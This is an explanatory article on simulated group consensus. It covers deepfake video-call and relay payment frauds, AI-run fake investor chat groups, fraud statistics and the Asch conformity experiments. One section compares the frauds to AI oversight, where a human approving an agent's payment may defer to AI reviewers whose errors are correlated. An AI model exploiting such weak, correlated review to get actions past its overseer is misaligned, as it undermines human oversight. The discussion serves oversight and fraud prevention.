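# Simulated group consensus: why it stops people checking, and what AI fraud implies for the oversight of AI

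## What is simulated group consensus?

Simulated group consensus occurs when several people or systems appear to agree independently, but their agreement comes from one source or from several sources that share a cause. The crowd of accomplices around a street gambling table is an old example. In newer ones, fraudsters use artificial intelligence (AI) to fake a meeting of colleagues, an executive backed by a lawyer, or a chat group of satisfied investors. Simulated consensus can also arise without a fraudster, as when several AI models give the same wrong answer because they learned from the same data. It matters for AI safety as well as for fraud, because a person supervising an AI system may find that other AI systems have already approved its work.

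In a hypothetical case, a clerk in a company's finance department receives an email that appears to come from the finance director, asking for $400,000 to be sent to an unfamiliar supplier by the end of the day. The clerk suspects fraud and writes back to say so. The reply invites the clerk to a video call, where the clerk recognises all five people: the director, the head of legal and three colleagues from other offices. All five are deepfakes, meaning AI-generated or AI-altered video, images or audio that imitate real people. They talk about the purchase as if they had settled it weeks ago, and one asks whether the money will arrive before the weekend. After the call, the clerk sends the payment.

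### What the five colleagues did

The call could have changed the clerk's mind in three ways, which are easy to run together.

The group appeared to confirm the director's identity. The clerk had first doubted that the director really wrote the email. Seeing a familiar face would remove much of that doubt, and seeing four more familiar people treat that person as the director would remove more. But one good imitation of the director might have been enough. A clerk who pays because the director seems real has drawn a fairly sensible conclusion from false evidence, and group pressure has little to do with it.

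The group also endorsed the request. The clerk could be certain of the director's identity and still wonder whether the payment was proper. Colleagues who seemed to know about the deal and find it routine gave the clerk a reason to think it was. Psychologists call it informational influence when people follow others because they take the agreement as evidence of what is true. Social proof is a looser, everyday term for treating what others do or say as a guide to the right action. Five people seemed to have judged the payment, but all five opinions came from the fraudster. The mistake of counting several reports as separate evidence when they share a source is called correlation neglect.

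The group also made it awkward to raise a challenge, because that would have meant asking five senior people to prove they were real. Normative influence means following others to avoid the disapproval that comes with standing apart, and it can sway people even when their private doubts are as strong as before. Informational and normative influence both lead to conformity, a change in one's stated judgment or behaviour to match a group, which psychologists have long studied in the laboratory.

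The director's rank can also influence people, whether or not a group is present. Authority is a recognised right to give instructions, and it can lead people to comply without judging the instruction. *Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2009) treats it separately from the effect of a crowd. Frank Stajano is a computer security researcher, and Paul Wilson staged confidence tricks on unsuspecting members of the public for the BBC series *The Real Hustle*. In one trick, Wilson posed as a policeman, ordered a man to stay in his seat and drove off with the man's money. The man sat there for over twenty minutes, although there was no group around him. The crowd matters far more in three-card monte, a street game in which players bet on the position of a card. Most of the other players and onlookers are accomplices, or "shills", whose winnings persuade the newcomer that the game can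 be beaten. Stajano and Wilson judged the shills at least as important as the sleight of hand.

Their principles are generalisations from a practitioner's experience, and the footage behind them over-represents tricks that worked. In one episode, a woman refused to give her personal details to a fake recruitment agency, and the producer cut her from the broadcast. So the tricks show that authority and crowds can influence people, but not how often they do or how much each contributes.

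In the invented case, too, we can learn very little from the outcome alone, because the bank record would be the same in each of the following situations. If the clerk would have paid after a private call with the director, the other four faces made no difference. If the clerk paid because the others seemed to know about the deal, their apparent endorsement led to the payment. If the clerk was still suspicious after the call and paid anyway, awkwardness and rank are more likely causes.

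The clerk never attempted independent verification, which means checking a claim through a channel or evidence that whoever makes the claim does not control. The fraudster had sent the invitation to the video call, so the call was not an independent check, even though it felt like one. The clerk could have verified the request by calling the director on the number in the company directory.

### Payment fraud before AI

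The invented case is a variant of business email compromise, the usual name for payment fraud by impersonation. In the basic form described by the BBB, a North American consumer organisation, a criminal poses as the chief executive in an email from a forged or hacked account and asks someone in finance to wire money, often giving a plausible reason. JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' guidance, lists several variants. In one, a supposed supplier asks for payment into a new account. In another, criminals hack an employee's account and use it to request invoice payments from several vendors among the employee's contacts. In a third, a supposed lawyer writes about a confidential or urgent matter, often at the close of the business day. A lawyer has professional standing, and such a matter gives the victim a reason not to ask around.

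Fraud can succeed without a simulated group or AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which collects complaints made to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes an elderly buyer in Missouri who was about to complete a property purchase. An email that seemed to come from the title company gave instructions for wiring more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. That one well-timed email was enough to get the buyer to send the money, though the FBI and the banks froze it.

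The standard defence against email fraud was to verify the request outside email. In 2018 the FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* advised companies to telephone the requester before complying, and to consider having two people approve every transfer. This advice relied on text being much easier to forge than a voice or a second colleague. It also relied on the two approvers checking independently, but two people who attend the same staged call and then approve the transfer provide only one check.

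Fraudsters used video meetings before they could fake them well. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* notice on virtual meetings reported a rise in complaints about this between 2019 and 2021, as offices moved online. A criminal would take over a chief executive's email account, invite employees to a video meeting, and show a still photograph with no sound or with deepfake audio. The criminal would blame faulty equipment, then give the payment order in the meeting's chat or a later email. This crude imitation of one person only had to make the written order look genuine.

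### What cheap imitation added

Voices became practical to fake first. Current software can produce new speech in a person's voice from a short recording. *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, a 2026 paper on voice identity, cites an experiment with clones of more than 200 speakers, in which listeners took the clone and the original for the same person in about 80% of trials. They recognised AI-generated recordings as such only about 60% of the time. A clerk who has worked with the director for years might do better, but is not listening for a fake during a meeting.

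Claims about faces need more caution. UNICRI (2026), the United Nations' crime research institute, says criminals can use a handful of social media photos to impersonate anyone live on camera. But the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examined 17 face-swapping tools and found that many were imperfect, though some could already impersonate people convincingly in real time. That analysis was mainly about defeating banks' identity checks on new customers, which is a different task from holding a conversation with someone's colleague.

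*SENTRY* (2026), a paper on detecting fake calls, states as background that a convincing cloned voice costs almost nothing, but does not measure the cost. The trade publication Biometric Update gives prices of $10 to $50 for a deepfake image service and $1,000 to $10,000 for renting face-swapping software. The average business email compromise complaint to the FBI in 2025 involved a loss of about $123,000, so one success would cover even the more expensive software many times over. According to Rediff's *Interpol Warns of Soaring Financial Fraud Fueled by AI* (2026), INTERPOL reports that fraudsters in the Asia-Pacific region have already used cloned voices to imitate executives during live phone calls and authorise transfers. A phone call is therefore a weak check if the fraudster places it.

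For simulated consensus, the price of each additional imitation matters more than the price of the first. A monte crew has to recruit shills and share the takings with them, and any of them can talk to the police. Email fraud avoided those problems but could not put witnesses in front of the victim. With imitation software, adding another colleague to the call takes some photographs and a short recording, and most of the extra colleagues barely need to speak. This is an inference from the price of single imitations, and a live meeting of five is surely harder to run than five separate clips. Still, fraudsters have staged such meetings, most famously to defraud the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong.

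People who study politics worry about the same change. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of a "synthetic consensus" in which one operator runs thousands of AI personas that look like unconnected citizens. Sockpuppets and astroturfing are older, cruder versions. A sockpuppet is one of several online identities that one person uses to feign support for an opinion, and astroturfing is the same practice on the scale of a political campaign. Schroeder and colleagues present much of the harm as conditional, and they caution that Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter, which people ran by hand, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

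### What the official figures count

The FBI published its figures for 2025 in April 2026. This edition was the first with a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

| Complaints to the FBI, 2025 | Number | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |
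| "AI related", all types of crime | 22,364 | $893 million |
| Investment fraud mentioning AI | 4,356 | $632 million |
| Business email compromise mentioning AI | 135 | $30.3 million |

Business email compromise was the second most costly type of crime, after investment fraud. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) gives a much larger figure of $55.5 billion in "exposed" losses between October 2013 and December 2023. That total is not comparable with the annual figures because it is worldwide, covers a decade, and draws on police reports and bank filings as well as complaints.

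The AI rows count complaints that the FBI labels "AI related" because the information in them contains a reference to AI. No one has to establish that the criminal used AI, or that the fraud succeeded because of it. The count can therefore include victims who merely suspect a chatbot wrote the email, and omit those who never noticed that a voice was cloned. On this measure, AI appears in about one in 180 complaints of business email compromise and 1% of the losses. The true share could be a good deal higher. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime also accounts for only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints, so some cases may be uncounted.

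The FBI believes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. It bases this on the gap between the $632 million lost in investment complaints that mention AI and the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud as a whole. But there would be the same gap if most of those frauds had made little use of AI.

The trend is also inconclusive. Losses to business email compromise rose 10% between 2024 and 2025, but were only 3% higher in 2025 than in 2023. Investment fraud losses grew 89% over the same two years. The totals do not yet show that cheap imitation has transformed payment fraud against companies, although a few very large cases could matter greatly to the firms concerned while barely changing a $3 billion total.

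The FBI's fraud categories don't record how many people a fraudster pretended to be. The closest category is the "investment club" scam, which accounted for roughly 1,600 complaints and $160 million in losses in 2025. Evidence on how often fraudsters stage a group, and whether the group helps them, has to come from individual cases and experiments.

### The parallel with overseeing AI

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, such as editing code or making payments. Its overseer is the person responsible for approving, checking or stopping what it does. Suppose an agent handles a company's supplier accounts and proposes to change one supplier's bank details and release an overdue payment. Three other models review the proposal and approve it, each with a short reason. The overseer has forty more proposals waiting, and can either approve this one in a second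 or spend ten minutes ringing the supplier to check.

The overseer's position partly resembles the clerk's. Vouching for identity mostly doesn't apply, since the overseer knows that the reviewers are machines, though perhaps not whether the three are one model under three names. Endorsement applies most directly. Three approvals look like three opinions, but they may provide less evidence than that if the models have correlated errors, meaning that different models make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. The reviewers may also all have relied on the agent's own summary of what it was doing. It is less clear how awkwardness applies. There is nobody on a screen to offend, but a manager may well ask why the overseer held up a payment that three systems had cleared.

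Automation bias is another rival explanation, much like the one about the director alone. It means relying too readily on an automated system's output and so missing its errors. An overseer with this bias would let the payment through after one approval, and the second and third would change nothing.

It is also not obvious that the overseer should check. Usually nobody is trying to deceive anyone, the models may be right more often than a tired person with forty proposals to read, and an overseer who phones every supplier loses most of the benefit of having the agent. Whether three approvals justify skipping the call depends on how independent they are. Evidence from fraud victims can only partly show whether the approvals cause overseers to skip it, justified or not.

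## What happened in the documented frauds?

Fraudsters have staged agreement in three main ways. In a staged meeting, the victim sees several familiar people on a video call. In a relay, one impostor asks for help with a confidential deal and sends the victim to a second impostor, usually a lawyer, who seems to know all about it. In a staged crowd, the victim joins a chat group whose members already seem to be making money. Some fraudsters combine these methods, as in both Singapore cases below, which involved a false lawyer and a staged meeting.

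Most of the facts come from police, prosecutors, companies that lost money and, for the chat groups, a security firm. These sources know much more about what the fraudsters did than about what the victims were thinking. They also mainly cover frauds that succeeded, because failed attempts, such as a suspicious email that a clerk deletes, rarely make the news.

### The meeting at Arup

In January 2024 a finance employee at Arup's Hong Kong office received an email that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK, asking for help with a secret transaction. According to SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, the employee at first suspected phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into handing over money or information.

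The employee was then invited to a group video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Newser's *Only One Person on Costly Video Call Wasn't a Deepfake* reports that they all seemed to support the request. The employee set his suspicion aside and, within a week, made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. According to Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, he realised it was a fraud after checking with the UK head office. If he had checked before the first transfer, he would probably have discovered the fraud before sending any money.

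The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, gives the fullest official account but does not name the firm. The police believed that the fraudster had prepared the meeting using public video clips and recordings of the officer's voice. Because the meeting was a recording, the employee and the fraudster never interacted during it. The fraudster gave a payment instruction, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message.

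The employee could watch his supposed colleagues, but they could not have answered his questions, which gave the fraudster a good reason to finish quickly. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the false chief financial officer spent most of the meeting giving instructions and then ended it in a hurry. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the police cybercrime bureau, said fraudsters often claim to be too busy to stay so that the employee does not ask for clarification.

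Police and press accounts differ on how many people the fraudster imitated. The government's reply mentions only one impersonated officer. But Hong Kong Free Press reports that Baron Chan, an acting senior superintendent, told reporters that everyone on the call except the victim was an imitation. In *Finance worker pays out $25 million after video call*, Chen and Magramo quote him as telling the city's public broadcaster that "everyone [he saw] was fake". The Standard reports that four to six staff were in the meeting, but describes only the chief financial officer's speech as a deepfake. These accounts could all be right if the chief financial officer did the talking and the others did little more than appear on screen. The simulated consensus would then have consisted largely of people who were present and did not object.

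The police also told The Standard that other employees of the company had received instructions to attend the call. If any of them joined, the victim may have been on the call with real colleagues who were also deceived, although Baron Chan's description rules this out.

The accounts also differ on whether there were private calls. The Standard reports that the scammer used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video conferences with Hong Kong staff to make the story more credible. The government's reply describes only the group meeting and the messages after it. The difference matters because a private call might have been enough, as with the hypothetical clerk. It is unclear whether the victim himself received such a call or only other staff did. The government's reply came almost five months after the police received the case, so it probably reflects more investigation, but it does not deny that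 there were private calls.

A smaller disagreement concerns where the footage came from. Baron Chan said the fraudsters had found video and audio of their targets on YouTube, while the public broadcaster, cited by Newser, said they built the characters from genuine online conferences. A publicly posted conference would fit both accounts. Private recordings would suggest that the fraudsters had got into Arup's systems, which the company says did not happen. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’*. Social engineering means manipulating people instead of breaking into computers.

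Arup told Fortune that the loss had not affected its financial stability. In June 2024 the police were still investigating, and public accounts of the case mention no recovered money.

### Other staged meetings

On 20 May 2024, three days after Fortune named Arup as the victim of an earlier fraud, an employee of a multinational trading company in Hong Kong received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer of its UK head office. In a video conference that lasted nearly 30 minutes, the impostor then told the employee to send almost HK$4 million to a local bank account. According to the government's June reply, the fraudster had altered public videos and played them during the call.

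The reply mentions no other participants, so this fraud may have succeeded with a single impostor. The sum was about a fiftieth of Arup's loss, but two cases aren't enough to show that using more impostors brings in more money, especially since the employees worked for different companies and may have had very different authority to make payments.

Official records suggest that such calls were rare in Hong Kong at the time. The police began keeping separate statistics on deepfake fraud in 2023. For January to November 2024, the Hong Kong government's *LCQ21* lists three cases: the two video conferences already described and an online dating and cryptocurrency syndicate. By comparison, The Standard gives almost 32,000 technology crimes for the first eleven months of 2023. Greig, however, believes that frauds like Arup's happen more often than many people realise. The records and Greig could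 both be right if companies prefer to absorb such losses quietly, but the police figures don't show how many do.

The fraudsters in a 2025 Singapore case did more to prepare their victim before the meeting. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025), the finance director of a multinational company received a WhatsApp message on 24 March from someone posing as the chief financial officer, who told him to attend a video conference about restructuring the regional business and to contact a partner at a law firm. The supposed lawyer then called him, stressed the project's importance and the need for confidentiality, and had him sign a non-disclosure agreement.

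The fraudsters had scheduled the meeting for 26 March, but on the 25th they told him it would take place that day. On the Zoom call he saw deepfakes of the chief executive and others. During the meeting and in later messages from the "lawyer", the fraudsters told him to pay more than US$499,000 into another company's account in Singapore, and he did so the next day. They controlled that account and quickly moved almost all the money to Hong Kong.

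The agreement here built up over two days. Before the finance director saw the group, he had heard the same story from two apparently separate people and had signed a document that discouraged him from discussing it with anyone else. Bringing the meeting forward also gave him less time to ask around. The police mention no doubts on his part until 27 March, when the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million. That request led him to alert his bank, HSBC, which contacted the police. The company's money was safe because on 28 March the Hong Kong police withheld everything that had reached accounts there, and the Singapore police seized the remaining US$5,000 or so.

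In May 2026 another Singapore case came to light, in which fraudsters impersonated politicians instead of company executives. They targeted business people who had dealt with government officials before, according to Mothership's *Fake Zoom call with PM Wong* (2026). Someone posing as the Secretary to the Cabinet sent the victim a WhatsApp message inviting him to a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. SUTD's *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister’s Secretary using deepfake technology* (2026), a university's summary of a newspaper report, adds that the fraudsters asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement.

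The police later obtained a recording of the meeting. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) lists the supposed participants. They included Singapore's president and prime minister, another minister, representatives of the central bank, Canada's foreign minister, an adviser to the president of the United Arab Emirates, and people from the investment company BlackRock and Dubai's financial centre. The supposed participants discussed the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. Someone introduced the victim as one of the private-sector participants, and a deepfake of Wong acknowledged the victim's attendance in the closing remarks.

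The police concluded that the videos of the speakers were pre-recorded, much as in the Arup case, but the fraudsters had prepared at least some of the material for this victim. The prime minister appeared to acknowledge him, which gave him less reason to suspect that he was watching a recording. The meeting also gave him a role, since the other private-sector guests seemed to have accepted the same invitation.

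The imitation had visible faults. Speech did not match the speakers' lips, all of it came from one account on the call, and the backgrounds looked distorted. Investigators who already knew about the fraud found these faults when they studied the footage. There is no report that the victim noticed any of them during the meeting.

The request for money came after the meeting, when a scammer posing as a lawyer contacted the victim and persuaded him to provide what he believed was urgent funding for the government, with a promise of repayment within 15 days. He transferred at least S$4.9 million, or US$3.8 million according to the South China Morning Post's *How a victim lost US$3.8 million in Singapore deepfake Zoom scam*. The money went to a corporate account in a series of transactions, according to a police statement quoted on the financial news site Caproasia. The victim eventually felt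 that something was wrong and on 14 May contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet, who knew nothing of the matter. A few days earlier, the police had charged three people with SIM card offences connected to previous frauds of the same type. The police have not announced any recovery of the victim's money.

### Fideuram and the lawyer's voice

A relay needs no group call. The impostors appear one at a time, and the victim puts their stories together.

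In February 2026 fraudsters took about €95 million from Fideuram, an Italian bank that manages around €450 billion and belongs to the Intesa Sanpaolo group. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) describes the fraud, drawing on an investigation by the newspaper Corriere della Sera. Paolo Molesini, then Fideuram's chairman, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, the chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo. The sender urgently wanted Fideuram to make some transfers so that the group would not miss an international deal. He hinted that technical problems prevented Intesa from making the payments itself.

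That detail explained why a huge parent company needed its subsidiary to pay. The amount requested did not stand out either, since transfers approaching €100 million are normal in deals of this kind.

Someone claiming to be Paolo Nastasi, the head of the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy, then phoned Molesini and offered to act as an intermediary. Molesini knew Nastasi and thought he recognised his voice, but the fraudsters had cloned it with AI. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm followed, naming the companies and accounts that should receive the money. Molesini asked Fideuram's chief financial officer to make the transfers, most of which went to China and Hong Kong.

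The chief financial officer was dealing with the real chairman, so verifying Molesini's identity would not have exposed the fake deal behind his instruction. The two men also provided only one check, because the chief financial officer apparently relied on what the chairman had heard from the impostors. None of the public accounts describes either man having doubts.

il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) credits the bank's internal controls with raising the alarm. A bank in China then blocked and returned more than €40 million, and investigators traced another €13 million to Portugal, where a judge ordered its seizure. At least €36 million is still missing, and the fraudsters have probably converted it into cryptocurrency. These rounded amounts fall a few million euros short of the total, and Il Post gives a vaguer and apparently larger figure for Portugal. Molesini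 is not under investigation. He resigned as chairman in March, citing personal reasons.

The same newspaper compares the case with an earlier fraud against Massimo Moratti, the former president of the football club Inter Milan. A man posing as Italy's defence minister asked Moratti for €1 million to free two hostages, who did not exist. Prosecutors later recovered nearly all the money. The short account mentions only one impostor, so a request from someone powerful may have been enough to persuade him.

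### The New York indictment

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment that describes a relay on a much larger scale. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) names the defendants as Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. Police arrested them in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, and the US is seeking their extradition. The account that follows is the prosecutors' version, which no court has tested, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

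According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the alleged scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026 and took more than $129 million. The conspirators would pose as a company's chief executive and ask an employee, often in the accounting department, for help with a confidential transaction. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that they made first contact by email and backed it up with a telephone or video call in the executive's cloned voice, sometimes with an imitation of the executive's face. Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, adds that they sometimes sent messages through electronic signature services such as DocuSign.

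The false chief executive would then tell the employee to contact a lawyer at a large international firm who was supposedly working on the same deal. The conspirators also played the lawyer, who eventually told the employee where to send the money.

In the Fideuram case the lawyer phoned the victim, but here the employee was supposed to contact the lawyer. Doing so might well have felt like checking the story, but the employee would presumably have used contact details the conspirators had supplied.

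Prosecutors say that Soall usually played the British lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys*, reports that the script was meant to persuade victims not to discuss the conversations with fellow employees. The Associated Press describes it as a way for Soall to sound like a real lawyer. It could easily have served both purposes, because lawyers do ask clients to keep deals confidential. If the prosecutors are right, the conspirators treated the victim's colleagues as a threat and prepared for it.

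The prosecutors itemise losses at six organisations, without naming them:

| Organisation | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

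These come to $31.9 million, about a quarter of the alleged total. The money went to accounts in several countries, and the conspirators then converted it into cryptocurrency. As Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) points out, prosecutors have not said whether anyone has recovered any of it. They also have not explained how each company discovered the fraud.

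### The OPCOPRO investors

The third method is slower and targets private savers. In October 2025, people began to receive text messages, supposedly from a well-known financial firm, that promised returns of more than 70% on a stock. A link led to a WhatsApp group. The operation used the brand name OPCOPRO. Check Point, a security company, investigated it and focused on the groups that chatted in Hebrew.

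A typical group had around 90 members. Two supposed experts led the discussion, published market commentary and answered questions. The other members asked convenient questions, thanked the experts and reported profits, and none ever expressed doubt or disagreed. Some also wrote to the victim privately to answer questions in a friendly way, give examples of their own gains and encourage the victim to take part. A victim who was wary of the group could therefore ask a member for a second opinion and hear the same thing.

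Check Point concluded that the members were not real users. Their phone numbers were unreachable and belonged to internet calling services, and caller databases linked the numbers to unrelated people. Their profile pictures appeared nowhere else online. The group celebrated successful trades every day, but only after the market had closed. In one case, the claimed price was one the stock had never reached that day.

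The fraudsters also produced material that looked like outside confirmation: several company websites, press releases on paid distribution services, references to US regulatory filings and claims of partnership with established financial firms. A victim who searched for the company's name would have found these pages and might have thought they came from different sources. The firm named in the original text message told Check Point it had no connection with the scheme.

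The experts offered access to a trading app only after weeks of this, and promised returns of 370% to 700% within a few months. Victims could download the app from the official Apple and Google stores. They uploaded identity documents and deposited money or cryptocurrency, and the app displayed whatever balances and profits the fraudsters chose. When Check Point published its findings, Google had removed the app but Apple still offered it.

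The evidence that the members were fake is stronger than the evidence that AI ran them. Check Point cites messages that switched language mid-sentence, instant replies, and prose without slang or typos. These are reasonable signs of a language model, but people using scripts and translation software might produce some of the same signs. Check Point also sells protection against such scams and promotes its product in the same article, which gives it a reason to present the threat as new and serious.

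It also doesn't give the number of victims or their total losses. The groups show what fraudsters thought would persuade people, but not how many people who joined went on to pay, or whether ninety members persuaded them better than nine would have.

### Attempts that failed

Prosecutors in the New York case also describe a payment that did not go through. In October 2024, according to Edelson, an employee at a large New York investment firm received a message that appeared to come from the chief executive, asking for help with a deal. The employee had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and contact a lawyer at a prominent firm. The employee authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the investment firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment.

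This attempt resembled the successful ones until somebody else had to deal with the payment. That person had presumably not spoken to the false chief executive or the false lawyer. At Fideuram, by contrast, the second person to handle the payment acted on the chairman's word.

Most failures probably happen much earlier and leave less of a record. Prakash mentions the advertising company WPP among the targets of deepfakes, and recalls that an executive at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had accused scammers of making a "hologram" of him to gain access to project teams. The New York indictment gives a better idea of the scale, as it alleges that the defendants targeted thousands of companies. The six itemised losses average $5.3 million. If the other victims lost similar amounts, about two dozen companies paid the total of $129 million, or around 1% of the targets at most. This estimate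 is very rough, because smaller losses would mean more victims, and some of the "targets" may have received one email and ignored it. Still, the relay seems to have failed far more often than it worked.

### The cases compared

The Arup employee and the Singapore businessman discovered the fraud after contacting the real organisation or official. The Singapore finance director became suspicious after a second demand for money, and at Fideuram and the New York investment firm the institution's own staff or controls intervened. Nobody is reported to have exposed the fraud by spotting a flaw in a voice or a face in any of the cases where we know how it was discovered.

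Speed seems to have helped in recovering the money. In the 2025 Singapore case, the victim alerted the bank a day after paying, and the police secured the full amount. At Arup, a week passed between the first contact and the discovery. Fideuram's partial recovery shows that luck and the cooperation of foreign banks also mattered.

| Case | How the fraudsters staged agreement | Whom they simulated | What discouraged checking | How it came out | Money sent and recovered |
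|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, Hong Kong, January 2024 | Meeting | Chief financial officer and, by most accounts, several colleagues | Secrecy; a one-way call that ended abruptly | Employee checked with head office | About HK$200 million; no recovery reported |
| Trading company, Hong Kong, May 2024 | Video call, possibly with one impostor | Chief financial officer | Not reported | Not reported | Nearly HK$4 million; no recovery reported |
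| Multinational company, Singapore, March 2025 | Relay and meeting | Chief financial officer, lawyer, chief executive and others | Non-disclosure agreement; meeting brought forward | Fraudsters asked for more money | Over US$499,000; all secured |
| Businessman, Singapore, May 2026 | Meeting, then a lawyer | Political leaders, foreign officials, financial firms, lawyer | Confidentiality agreement; urgency | Victim contacted the real official | At least S$4.9 million; no recovery reported |
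| Fideuram, Italy, February 2026 | Relay | Parent company's chief executive, lawyer | Urgency; a plausible reason for the request | Bank's internal controls | About €95 million; at least €36 million missing |
| New York indictment, 2024 to 2026 (alleged) | Relay | Chief executives, lawyers | Confidentiality; a script urging silence | Not reported | Over $129 million; no recovery reported |
| New York investment firm, October 2024 (alleged) | Relay | Chief executive, lawyer | Non-disclosure agreement | Operations department intervened | $2.85 million authorised, then stopped |
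| OPCOPRO groups, from October 2025 | Crowd | Two experts and about 90 investors | Weeks without dissent; private reassurance | Security company's investigation | Total unknown |

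## Why do people go along with a unanimous group?

In a laboratory, researchers can change the group and keep everything else the same, whereas they can't rerun the Arup call with one impostor instead of several to see whether the employee still pays. The psychologist Solomon Asch set the pattern for laboratory experiments of this kind in the early 1950s, using a task so easy that people working alone almost never got it wrong.

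### Asch's line experiment

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes the procedure. A male college student joined a group of about eight others for what he thought was a test of eyesight. The experimenter showed the group a card with one vertical line and another with three, and asked everyone in turn to say aloud which of the three matched the first. The others were all confederates working for the experimenter. The participant sat second to last, so he heard nearly everyone's answer before giving his own.

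In 12 of the 18 rounds, the critical trials, the confederates all named the same wrong line, which was three quarters of an inch to an inch and three quarters too long or too short. They answered correctly in the other six, including the first two, so that the participant would trust them. Asch told them not to argue, stare or act surprised, so their answers were almost the only pressure on the participant.

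A control group of 37 students wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's and made errors on 0.7% of the critical trials. The 123 participants who faced a unanimous group made errors on 36.8% of them.

That average describes few participants well. About a quarter (24%) never gave a wrong answer on a critical trial, and just over half gave three or fewer. But 35 people gave at least eight wrong answers out of twelve, and they accounted for about three fifths of all the errors. People also settled into a pattern quickly. Of those who ever went along with the group, more than half had done so by the second critical trial, and only 7% first did so in the second half of the experiment. Asch could not tell whether people were consistent because of their character or because they felt committed to their first answers.

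Asch interviewed the participants afterwards. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), he reports that some who yielded had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the group was right. Others did not want to spoil his results. Many went along even though they suspected that the group were "sheep" following the first speaker, or that an optical illusion had fooled the group. Some still saw the lines correctly but could not bear to oppose everyone openly. People could therefore give the same wrong answer because they had changed their minds or because they did not want to stand out.

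### Believing the group or avoiding a scene

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, tried to separate the informational and normative causes. They repeated Asch's experiment with 101 students at New York University, using three confederates and 24 critical trials. On half the trials, the experimenter removed the lines before anyone answered.

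Some participants sat face to face with the confederates. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button and watched lights that supposedly showed three other students' answers. An accomplice actually controlled the lights. In one version of this anonymous set-up, the experimenters told participants that their group was one of twenty and that each member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of Broadway tickets. In other versions, participants wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's.

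| Condition in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment | Average errors out of 24 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 | 30% |
| Anonymous | 5.92 | 25% |
| Anonymous, with a group prize | 12.47 | 52% |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on an erasable pad | 3.90 | 16% |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on an unsigned sheet | 1.37 | 6% |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.38 | 6% |

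Anonymity reduced errors by only about a sixth, though it should weaken normative influence because nobody can disapprove of a person they cannot identify. Deutsch and Gerard inferred that people were also treating the others' answers as information. They pointed out that this kind of influence does not require a group, since a person might equally defer to a measuring instrument that had always been right before.

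The prize more than doubled the errors, and seven of the fifteen people in that condition said, without being asked, that they had felt an obligation to the group. Deutsch and Gerard therefore attributed the increase to normative influence. But the prize was for accuracy, so anyone who repeated a wrong answer hurt the group's chances. Some participants may instead have assumed that people competing for tickets were looking at the lines more carefully, which would be informational influence.

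Privacy had a much larger effect in Asch's own test. He arranged for 14 participants to arrive "late", so that they wrote their answers down while the rest of the group spoke. Their error rate was 12.5%, about a third of the usual figure. This would suggest that most of the conformity in his main experiment was public agreement without private belief. One likely reason for the difference between the two studies is that Asch's group never learned what the participant had written, while Deutsch and Gerard's participants believed that their answers lit up on everyone's panel. Some of them also did not realise that the others could not tell whose answer was whose. Asch's version was not completely private either, since all but one of the 14 assumed that he would compare their answers with the group's. Both kinds of influence seem to be real, but these experiments do not show how much each contributes.

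Uncertainty made people more likely to follow the group. Deutsch and Gerard's participants made somewhat more errors when they had to remember the lines than when they could see them. In another of Asch's experiments, people judged whether one line was longer or shorter than another, after the group gave the opposite of the truth. The error rate was 57% when the lines differed by a quarter of an inch and 26% when they differed by three quarters. Some people still agreed with the group when it was wrong by seven inches.

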